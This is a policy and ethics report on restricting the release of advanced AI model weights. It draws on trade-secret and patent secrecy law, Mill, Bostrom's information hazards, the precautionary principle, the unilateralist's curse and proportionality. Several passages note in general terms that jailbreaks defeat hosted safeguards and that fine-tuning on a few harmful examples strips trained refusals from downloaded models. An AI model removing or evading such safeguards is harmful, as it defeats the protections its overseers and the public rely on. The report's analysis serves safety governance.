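# Public-interest grounds for restricting the release of advanced AI models

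## What releasing a model means and who can restrict it

Governments have long limited who may learn of, use or export technologies they judge valuable or dangerous. The United States keeps some patent applications secret and treats much nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Many states can let a rival manufacturer make a patented drug against the patent owner's wishes. Exporters of weapons and some software need permits, and scientists have sometimes voluntarily withheld findings about dangerous pathogens. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models now raise the same question of whether the public interest can justify delaying or preventing their release, and who has the authority to decide. Much depends on what the developer hands over, because only some forms of release leave it in control of the model.

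### Weights and the forms of release

The AI models behind chatbots use a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, explains that a developer trains a model by running it on many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs meet the developer's objective. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). The trained weights are stored in a set of files. In 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published *GLM-5.3*, a model with 753 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the training data or the computers used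 to train it.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. One level, staged access, is better understood as a timetable, since a developer who gives a model to a small group first and to wider groups later may pass through several of the other levels. Four positions matter for who can still intervene. In internal use, only the developer's staff can reach the model. With hosted access, outsiders use an app or an API (a channel for other software) to send requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. In a gated download, the developer sends the weights to approved recipients, such as researchers. With open weights, anyone can download them, though the licence may restrict their use. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training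 code and data.

| Form of release | Monitoring use | Updating the model | Cutting off a user | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing is outside |
| Hosted access | Yes, on the host's computers | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes | Yes, by switching the service off |
| Gated download | Only what recipients report | Only if recipients install the update | New downloads only | Only if recipients cooperate or a court compels them |
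| Open weights | No | Only if users install the update | No | No |

According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, whoever hosts a model can put content filters around it and control every point of access. Hosts can also monitor use closely. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards.

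None of these controls is fully reliable. Users find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks"), and Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently prevent all of them. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, such training can override the safeguards even though the weights never leave the host. But the host can still look for abuse and close the account when it finds some.

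Gated download is a middle case in which the developer chooses the recipients and can bind them by contract, but then depends on their honesty and the security of their computers. One leak turns a gated download into an open one, as happened in March 2023 with LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered to approved researchers.

### Why publication cannot be undone

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. Until then, a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, but it loses all of these options once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close it again.

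A released model is hard to recall because people can copy its weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their pages, and Bengio and colleagues think that deletion is a real barrier to many casual misusers. But it doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. Hugging Face's page for *GLM-5.3* has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 quantised versions (copies with less precise numbers, which need less memory) and three fine-tuned ones. One user may account for many downloads, so the number of people who downloaded the model may be smaller. A recall would still have to reach every holder, including those who got the weights from somebody else.

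Once people can download a model, they can also remove its safeguards. Filters are separate programs that users can leave out. Refusals trained into the model are slightly harder to remove, but Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them. One skilled team can then publish the altered model for people who lack the skill to do this themselves. Fixes also spread slowly, because users of a downloaded model get them only if they choose to install them, whereas a host can fix a flaw for all its users at once.

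A government that fails to stop the publication of a very large model might still limit its use by putting pressure on the companies that run it for others. A model with 753 billion weights fits on a disk but does not run on a laptop, and NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work. Pressure would be much less effective against a foreign government or a criminal group that owns its own machines.

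A developer that hosts a model can withdraw access and later restore it. On 12 June 2026, after a US export directive, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. On 30 June it announced that the government had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (notice quoted in Willison, 2026). But customers keep the outputs after a model is switched off, and a competitor can use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called "distillation" (Musser, 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*). Thieves might also take the weights from the host, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

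Because a release of weights is irreversible, a restriction has to come before publication to have its full effect. NTIA warned that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after the release of the models concerned. Irreversibility does not in itself make a release harmful. Its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, is a separate matter.

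### Disclosure, use and export

A restriction on disclosure limits who may learn or receive something, which for a model means keeping the weights from the public. A restriction on use leaves the thing available but rules out certain purposes or users. A restriction on export limits transfers to other countries. In US law, it also covers giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which is called a "deemed export".

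Disclosure, use and export can be controlled separately for a machine tool. A manufacturer may publish the design, sell the tool at home and still need a permit to ship it abroad. The host of a model can make similar distinctions by refusing customers from some countries, or by helping with programming but not with hacking. Once open weights are on a public website, however, people in every country can get them, whether or not the law counts the publication as an export, and limits on use become little more than requests. Many open-weight licences contain such limits, but NTIA called them hard to enforce, and Tse and colleagues add that the terms are often lost when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version. Restricting open weights therefore depends almost entirely on controlling disclosure.

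It also matters who imposes the restriction. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it decided to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, and gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have placed lasting restrictions on their models that are most capable of hacking, which organisations must register to use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Companies need no special legal power to make these decisions. They don't have to give anyone a hearing, they can reverse a decision at any time, and their competitors need not follow it. A state order also binds developers who disagree with it, so the state needs a legal power to issue one and may have to pay compensation or defend itself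 in court.

### Trade secrets and patents

Developers of closed models usually hold the weights as trade secrets, and the weights of a hosted model fit the U.S. legal definition well. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), business or technical information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

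Copyright and patents fit model weights badly. Musser argues that copyright requires a human author, while weights come out of a mathematical process. A patent requires a specific invention that is more than an abstract idea, while much progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. Written Description (2025), a patent-law blog, adds practical reasons to prefer secrecy. Secrecy is easy to maintain and may last longer than a patent, and a patent application can become public after as little as 18 months. A patent owner would also struggle to find out whether a rival was using the invention inside a closed system.

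The US Supreme Court compared patent and trade secret protection in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). Harshaw, a chemical manufacturer, began research in 1949 on a synthetic crystal that detects radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across. Former employees formed or joined a new company, Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within a year of its founding. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's holding that federal patent law prevented Ohio from protecting Harshaw's trade secrets.

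According to the Court, a patent gives the inventor the right to exclude everyone else, including anyone who independently makes the same invention, for a limited period (17 years at the time). In return, the inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it, which anyone may do once the patent expires. Trade secret law requires no disclosure but offers weaker protection. It protects the owner against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a rival who independently discovers the secret or reverse engineers the product.

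An inventor may keep an invention secret instead of disclosing it for a patent, so a developer has no general duty to publish its model's weights. Some laws require AI companies to disclose facts about their training data or safety testing. But the trade secret exemptions in proposed rules on safety plans generally let companies redact even information that matters for safety, as an analysis in Lawfare points out. A law that forced a company to reveal a trade secret might also raise constitutional problems, because in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which Musser discusses, the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property for which the government can owe compensation.

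The Court noted in *Kewanee* that a secret shared in confidence remains a secret. A gated download under a confidentiality agreement can therefore preserve the developer's trade-secret rights, while open release ends them. An order to withhold weights would affect developers very unevenly. A company that sells hosted access would lose almost nothing if it could keep selling it, since it meant to keep the weights secret anyway. An open-weight developer would lose the release and any business or research it had planned around it.

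Patent law lets the state override an invention's owner for a public purpose, either to restrict access to the invention or to widen it. A secrecy order forbids the inventor to disclose the invention and holds back the patent, so that fewer people learn of it. A compulsory licence lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for payment, so that more people can benefit. Neither fits AI models well. Secrecy orders apply to patent applications, which developers have little reason to file for model weights. A compulsory licence assumes that the patent has already disclosed how to make the product, but permission to use secret weights is useless to someone who does not have them.

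### Five questions for any restriction

Devices as unlike as these become comparable, with each other and with a possible order to withhold weights, through the same five questions.

1. What ground does the restriction need? Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, which begins with inventions in which the government has a property interest, it is enough that publication "might" be detrimental to national security. A rule that required probable and serious harm would catch far fewer inventions.

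2. Who decides, and on what evidence? The same provision turns on the opinion of the head of the interested agency. With an unreleased AI model, much of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests, so an official who wants to overrule the developer may first have to rely on it.

3. How long does the restriction last? A secrecy order from a declared national emergency stays in force for six months after the emergency ends, in FindLaw's text of the same section, though the patent office may lift it earlier if the agency no longer objects to disclosure. A hold of two weeks needs much less justification than one with no end date.

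4. What does the state pay, and to whom? The patent secrecy statute includes a right to compensation for the inventor. Researchers and businesses who would have used the invention also bear a cost, and a payment to its owner does not reach them.

5. Who can review the decision? A court or a second agency can correct a mistaken order to withhold weights, at the cost of the delay, but no reviewer can correct a mistaken publication. This is a reason to let an urgent order take effect before the review, and an equally good reason to insist that the review comes quickly.

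## The ethical case for and against withholding knowledge

The question of what grounds a restriction needs is moral before it is legal. The main arguments for and against restriction predate today's AI models. Most concern dangerous goods or knowledge in general, so they need some adjustment to apply to model weights.

### Harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Under this rule, known as the harm principle, a model could be withheld because somebody might use it to break into a hospital's computers, for example, but not because adults might waste their time on it.

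Mill did not think that harm to others always justifies interference, because interference can do more harm than it prevents. He also thought that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them, since an official can describe almost any lawful activity as making some crime easier. In his example, the state could rightly ban poisons if people bought them only to commit murder, but people also buy them for harmless and useful purposes, and a ban would stop those purchases too. Mill rejected a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate, which would make honest purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He preferred to have sellers record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would provide evidence against poisoners while placing very little burden on honest buyers.

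Mill's remedy for goods with both good and bad uses was to have sellers keep a register of sales. A company that hosts a model can keep a similar register, but a publisher of open weights cannot, so for open weights the state is left with something close to the choice Mill wanted to avoid, between free sale and a ban.

Mill gave opinions much stronger protection than goods. He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they cannot be wrong, since people discover their mistakes only by letting others contradict them. He made an exception for incitement. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A model's weights are neither an opinion nor an incitement. An official who blocks their release usually fears them because they work, and does not think they are false. Mill's argument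 from fallibility therefore does little to protect the weights themselves. But it applies to the official's estimate of the danger, which may be wrong and which outsiders can hardly check without the model.

### Information hazards

Mill valued free discussion largely because it corrects errors. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm. He defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classified hazards by what is passed on (data, an idea, attention) and by the kind of harm that follows. Five of his types matter most for AI models.

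| Type | Source of the risk | Example from Bostrom | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific, detailed data | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen | The weights |
| Idea hazard | A general idea without the details | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb | News that a certain way of training works |
| Attention hazard | Pointing to something already public | Public debate that singles out viral weapons | An announcement that a model is too good at hacking to release |
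| Enemy hazard | An opponent learns something and grows stronger | Spies obtain the blueprints of a new weapon | A hostile army downloads the weights |
| Development hazard | Progress gives people in general dangerous abilities | The physics that led to nuclear weapons | Many groups build on a published model |

Model weights don't quite fit Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers true information, because a list of numbers is neither true nor false. But his data hazards include the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, which is dangerous for the same reason as weights: anyone who has it can use it.

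The catalogue also shows that withholding a model's weights can achieve little by itself. Withholding them addresses the data hazard but not the idea hazard, because showing that something is possible encourages others to repeat it. Trying to suppress information can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after British prime minister Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also suggests that a country far ahead in military technology may sometimes do better to slow its own research than to rely on secrecy, since its rivals will eventually copy what it invents. A developer that trains a dangerous model but never intends to publish it faces a similar problem, because someone may steal the weights.

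Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious these hazards are. He thought the best response in many cases is to do nothing, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. Where the danger comes from people knowing only part of the truth, telling them more may help. His typology can therefore identify a possible ground for restricting a model, but somebody still has to show that the hazard is real and large in each case.

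### Precaution and its critics

Nobody can know before a release how people will use a model. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting under such uncertainty, some much stronger than others. Sunstein (2003) quotes two versions in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

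Applied to AI, the Rio version would permit holding back a model before anyone had proved that it would do harm, while the Wingspread version would require the developer to prove that it was safe. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) come close to the Wingspread version in *Beyond the Binary*, arguing that developers should open a model's weights only on credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Like NTIA, they warn that evidence of danger may come only after release. They concede that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened, but do not accept this as evidence of safety.

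Sunstein, a legal scholar, rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because it gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market to avoid its side effects leaves patients with the disease. Similarly, a regulator who blocks a model leaves in place the software flaws that defenders would have found with it.

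According to Sunstein, the precautionary principle appears to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook the rest. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, notice dangers that come easily to mind, and focus on how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is. They also believe that nature is benign and ignore the side effects of regulation. Most of this applies to AI with little change. If criminals use a published model to attack a hospital, the attack will be in the news, but nobody will report on a hospital whose flaw a defender would have repaired with a model that was never released. The assumption that computers were safe before a model's release resembles the belief that nature is benign.

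This objection does not apply to every form of precaution. Sunstein himself accepts that a government may reasonably pay to prevent a small chance of disaster, as people do with insurance, and the Rio wording already specifies cost-effective measures. Irreversibility is also a reason to wait, whoever bears the burden of proof, because a month's delay can bring new evidence. But it justifies only delay, and only while somebody uses the time to test the model or repair the flaws it has found. Some harms from waiting are also irreversible, such as those from an attack that earlier release could have prevented.

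### The unilateralist's curse

The arguments so far leave out that several developers may reach the same capability at about the same time, and that any one of them can then make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if its members are careful and well-meaning.

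In their model, each of N agents can take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it does more good than harm. None of them knows the action's true value, so each makes an estimate that contains a random error. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each agent has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. All N agents judge correctly with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

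1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore about 65%. With five developers it would be 41%, and with twenty 88%. To bring the group's risk down to 10%, each of the ten would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1%.

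In the full model, the probability p that an agent mistakenly judges a harmful action to be beneficial depends on how harmful the action is. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. These probabilities rise as the true value gets closer to zero. The unilateralist's curse is therefore strongest for mildly harmful releases and weakest for plainly catastrophic ones, which hardly any well-meaning developer would misjudge.

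The figure of 65% rests on several assumptions. One is that the release is harmful, so the figure does not measure how many releases are. Another is that any of the ten developers can publish alone and that one publication is enough to cause all the harm. All ten are also assumed to want what is best for everybody, so the curse does not depend on greed, although commercial pressure would presumably make errors more likely. The least realistic assumption is that their errors are independent, because developers read the same research and use similar tests. If all ten relied on one faulty test, they would all make the same error, and the chance of a release would fall back to 10%. If they shared only some errors, the chance would be between 10% and 65%. Developers do still reach different decisions. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model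 that another company would consider too dangerous to open.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good in such a situation should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this. First, the agents can share their data and reasoning before they decide. Second, they can correct for the unilateralist's curse privately, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else turned out to be less optimistic. In one worked case, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, one of two agents only on an estimate above 0.54, and one of four only above 1. Third, they can defer to the group, through existing laws and customs or a majority vote, while keeping their own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought").

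The paper acknowledges weaknesses in all three approaches. Sharing the details of a dangerous discovery may spread the hazard, and few people can do the private calculation well. Deferring to national law moves the problem to the level of countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it. This last weakness matters a great deal for open weights, since a release in one country reaches all the others.

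The same mathematics can also support openness. When any one member of a group can block an action, good actions fail too often. If ten officials each had a veto over a beneficial release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it about 65% of the time. People seldom mention this half of the argument, and a forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that they tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

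Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, raises a harder objection to the principle of conformity. Most colleagues with the same access presumably thought that he should not leak them, so he would apparently have kept quiet had he followed the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that an imagined vote could include the public as well as those with access. The second reply is a large concession, because the answer then depends on who gets a vote, and an advanced AI model affects nearly everybody. Another forum essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that people mistake the curse for a flaw in all collective action, when agents who allow for their own fallibility are much less exposed to it. This agrees with the second remedy that Bostrom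 and colleagues propose. It also means that the 65% applies to developers who ignore the problem, and that those who know about it should do better.

### The case for openness

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. It also obliges states to respect the freedom that research needs. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives the fullest official reading of the article in *General comment No. 25* (2020). The committee reads the right as covering participation in science as well as its products, and extends it to ordinary people who do their own research. It also says that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results, that states should promote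 open science, and that secrecy is, in principle, contrary to the integrity of science.

On this reading, hosted access satisfies only part of the right. People benefit from the model's answers, but they cannot inspect it, change it freely or build on it without the host's permission. The argument is stronger against a state that stops a willing publisher than against a company that prefers not to publish, since the same article also protects authors' material interests in their work. The argument's legal force is also limited, as the general comment is not binding, and Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, describe the right to science as neglected.

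Openness also allows outsiders to check what developers say about their models. An independent researcher who has the weights can look for dangerous abilities or hidden faults and publish the results without the company's permission. A gated download can allow some of this scrutiny, but the developer chooses who examines the model. Even in its discussion of precaution, the committee insists that people should hear about the risks of a technology so that they can decide together whether to accept them. A government could partly meet that demand by publishing the test results of a model whose weights it withholds.

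Fair access is a separate argument for releasing weights openly. A university in a poor country can get open weights on the same terms as a bank in New York, although running a large model still costs money. Nobody can later cut either of them off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Özcan and colleagues cite figures from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024. That was about twice as many as a year earlier, and the number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America also surged. They also cite a European Commission study that estimated that open science contributes €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy. But open science covers far more than open weights, and they acknowledge that direct evidence on the economic effects of open-weight models is scarce.

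Finally, secrecy leaves power with those who hold the secret. Bostrom, who does not oppose all restriction, warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status and power inside the organisations that keep them, which gives insiders a personal reason to see publication as dangerous. Kantrowitz also believed that openness would make a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime. Sunstein gives the commercial example of European farmers, who invoked precaution against American competitors that were more likely to grow genetically modified crops. AI companies that sell hosted access have a similar motive, because a ban on open weights could remove some of their competitors. A model withheld for its hacking abilities also remains available to its owner, and perhaps to the owner's government,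 so the public has to trust them not to misuse it.

Bostrom adds that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry may itself be an information hazard, which he calls a norm hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception may weaken them. Withholding a single model would probably have a small effect on these norms, but the effect would be larger for a permanent review system that taught researchers to ask permission before they publish.

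### The proportionality test

There are serious reasons on both sides, so decision-makers need a method for weighing them. Courts in many countries use a proportionality test when a government restricts a right, and the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights applies a version of it to limits on the right to science. The restriction must have a basis in law and then pass four steps.

1. It serves a legitimate aim, which for the committee means the general welfare in a democratic society.
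2. It is capable of achieving that aim.
3. Among the measures reasonably capable of achieving it, the restriction is the one that limits rights least.
4. Its burdens do not outweigh its benefits.

A restriction is unjustified if it fails at any step. The committee places a strict burden of justification on the state for limits on the content of research, whereas the Wingspread rule would require the developer to prove its case. The committee is more willing to accept precaution about the uses of science. Model weights are hard to classify under this distinction because they are both a result of research and a product ready for use.

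Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. A software company could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own product, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and break in. A government with the legal power to stop the release is considering whether to do so.

Protecting hospitals, banks and households from attack is a legitimate aim and satisfies the harm principle, but shielding a domestic company from a foreign rival would not justify restricting a model's release. Since an order could serve both purposes, officials should have to name the attacks they expect it to prevent.

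Whether the order would work depends on the model's marginal risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, the order prevents almost no attacks and fails at the second step. If the nearest equivalent won't be available for four months, the order can prevent some attacks for about that long. The government would have to compare this model with the others available, because a high score on a hacking test would not be enough to establish its marginal risk.

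The third step excludes an indefinite ban if a milder measure would be enough. A licence that forbids criminal use is milder, but criminals will ignore it. Hosted access with identity checks and monitoring is a modern form of Mill's poison register, and it keeps the model available to most honest users. Developers could also delay release for a fixed period and give defenders the model first, so that they can fix the flaws they find and distribute the fixes. This would work only if the defenders included the volunteers who maintain widely used free software as well as large companies.

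The balance at the fourth step changes over time. In the first weeks, a hold may do a lot of good because defenders can repair the most dangerous flaws before criminals have the same tool. The benefit shrinks as other developers catch up, while the harm to researchers, small firms and excluded countries continues. On these assumptions, the test supports a hold of weeks or a few months, but not a permanent ban. Defenders would get early access, and the government could extend the hold past its end date only on new evidence. This conclusion depends heavily on how many attacks a hold prevents and how quickly defenders use the time, which are empirical questions.

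### A developer's duty and the state's power

A developer can have a moral duty to withhold a model even where the state has no right to force it to. Mill wrote that where enforcement would do more harm than good, people should judge their own conduct by conscience, and more strictly because nobody else can hold them to account. A developer that finds its model dangerous therefore cannot excuse releasing it by pointing out that no law forbids it.

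To justify forcing developers to withhold a model, the state has to show more than that withholding would be the better choice. If one developer withholds by mistake, its rivals may still publish, but a mistaken order that covers every developer stops them too. Developers who have looked at the same evidence and reasonably disagree are also owed reasons they can examine and a chance to contest them. And the power to issue such orders passes to later officials, who may use it less well than the first.

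The unilateralist's curse is the best argument for moving from voluntary restraint to a binding rule. If nine developers hold back out of conscience and the tenth publishes, the nine have given up their release for nothing, and only a rule that binds all ten could have prevented the harm. But a national law may not reach the tenth developer. Officials also should not rely only on evidence from developers who want the rule. A company with a closed model may sincerely believe that open weights are too dangerous, and may be right, but it would also profit from a ban.

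## Secrecy orders on patents and nuclear information

Patent offices publish inventions, so a government that treated weapons like any other invention would reveal their designs to its enemies. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials impose secrecy on individual patent applications. The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 restrict nuclear information as a category, without requiring an order for each case. These laws apply to private inventors as well as government laboratories, which makes them obvious precedents for ordering a company to withhold its model weights.

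### How a secrecy order works

The patent office screens applications for subjects that might matter to national security. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the low standard described earlier, that publication "might" be detrimental, is enough for a secrecy order. For a purely private invention, the U.S. Code uses "might" only at the screening stage. If the Commissioner for Patents thinks disclosure might be detrimental, he shows the application to the defence agencies, and everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgement. An agency can obtain an order only if it concludes that disclosure "would" be detrimental. Once it says so, the Commissioner must issue the order.

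The US patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest lets the owner file in certain foreign countries and use the technical data widely, as long as nobody exports it unlawfully. A stricter type treats the contents of the application like any other classified material. A general order covers whatever the other two do not. Under all three, the office continues to examine the application but stops short of granting the patent.

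An order lasts for up to a year. The office must renew it whenever the agency that requested it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. In wartime, orders run without renewal until a year after hostilities end, and a declared emergency has a similar effect. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950, during the Korean War, so yearly renewals did not begin until the late 1970s.

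Anyone who knows of a secrecy order and wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The patent office may also treat the application as abandoned from the time of the violation, in which case the inventor loses the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention. The law also requires a licence for any foreign application made within six months of the US one, to stop inventors from avoiding the system by filing abroad first.

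Inventors can claim compensation once the patent office has told them that it would grant the patent if there were no secrecy order. They apply to the agency that caused the order, and can claim for both the damage from secrecy and the government's own use of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of the sum it considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest. For example, an agency that values the loss at $400,000 can award at most $300,000, and the inventor may ask a court for the other $100,000, or for more if the agency's estimate was too low. The 75% rule limits what the agency can award before a court has looked at the claim, and is not an automatic loss of a quarter of the value, as critics sometimes describe it.

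An owner who wants the order lifted can petition the USPTO and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But the USPTO forwards each petition to the appropriate defence agency for decision, usually the one that wanted secrecy. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and twenty for permission to disclose an invention or for a change in the order's terms.

### The number of orders

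New secrecy orders are rare. About 50 of the 600,000 patent applications that arrive each year, or one in 12,000, end in one, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Many more orders are in force because agencies seldom let them end. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that obtains the figures from the patent office, counted 5,909 in 1993. The total had fallen to 4,942 by the end of fiscal 2006, then rose to 5,792 by the end of fiscal 2018. The group's *Invention Secrecy* gives 6,471 for the end of fiscal 2024. The newest figure, 6,543 in February 2026, comes from patent attorney Hansen's video *Your patent sucks* (2026).

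In fiscal 2018, agencies imposed 85 secrecy orders and lifted 77, out of nearly 5,800 in effect. They renewed almost 99% of the existing orders. In fiscal 2013, they lifted only 21, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2013). Some of these inventions may still be dangerous after decades, but it is hard to believe that nearly all are. The yearly review almost always ends in renewal, so it gives inventors little protection.

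Most secrecy orders probably concern work that the government paid for or took part in. Officials call orders on inventions in which the government has no stake "John Doe" orders. These numbered 21 in fiscal 2013, 43 in fiscal 2018 and, according to Hansen, 18 in fiscal 2025. They are the closest parallel to an order against an AI developer that built its model with its own money.

### Section 22 of the UK Patents Act

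Britain has a similar system under section 22 of the *Patents Act 1977*. Examiners in a security section of the patent office read every application, and the office notifies the applicant within six weeks of filing if it imposes secrecy. The table lists the main differences, based on the UK Intellectual Property Office's manual for examiners, *Section 22*.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
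| Ground | National security | National security or the safety of the public |
| Who imposes secrecy | The patent office, which must do so if a defence agency asks | The head of the patent office, who may do so, using a minister's list for national security |
| Length | One year, renewable without limit | National security: until revoked. Public safety: 21 months, unless a minister confirms it |
| Review | The agency decides each year, and the office notifies the owner of a renewal | A minister reconsiders within nine months of filing and then at least yearly, without telling the applicant |
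| Appeal against the order | To the Secretary of Commerce | None |
| Compensation | A right to claim, and to sue | A payment for hardship, if the minister and the Treasury think it reasonable |

British inventors have weaker rights to appeal and compensation than American inventors, but they can learn more about the rules. The British patent office publishes a list of sensitive technologies, with parts redacted for national security. The Federation of American Scientists reported in its account of the 2018 figures that the US government had not released its current criteria, although older lists are public.

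The public-safety ground has no counterpart in the US Act. It could cover an invention that would help criminals but not a foreign army, which is close to what people fear from a model that is good at hacking. It also expires unless a minister takes responsibility for continuing it. However, there is almost no experience of using it to learn from. CIPA (2022), the professional body for British patent attorneys, reports around 100 applications a year under section 22 and notes that officials rarely, if ever, use the public-safety ground.

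### What secrecy did to invention in the Second World War

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the United States issued far more of them than it has in recent years. In July 1940 Congress revived a First World War power to keep inventions secret. Patent examiners sent applications that concerned national defence to a special office, where staff from four agencies read them. One reviewer asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. By June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 orders, on inventions including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. That was about one for every 25 patent applications, compared with one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. The patent office lifted nearly all of the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year,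 most of them on nuclear energy.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the sudden end of the wartime secrecy programme to measure its effects. From the archives of the wartime agencies, he identified 8,475 applications under secrecy orders, about three quarters of the total, and found that 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He linked them to the record of nearly 2.5 million US patents granted between 1920 and 1979. As a check, he also followed 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not restrict. He excluded the Manhattan Project because its patents stayed secret after 1945.

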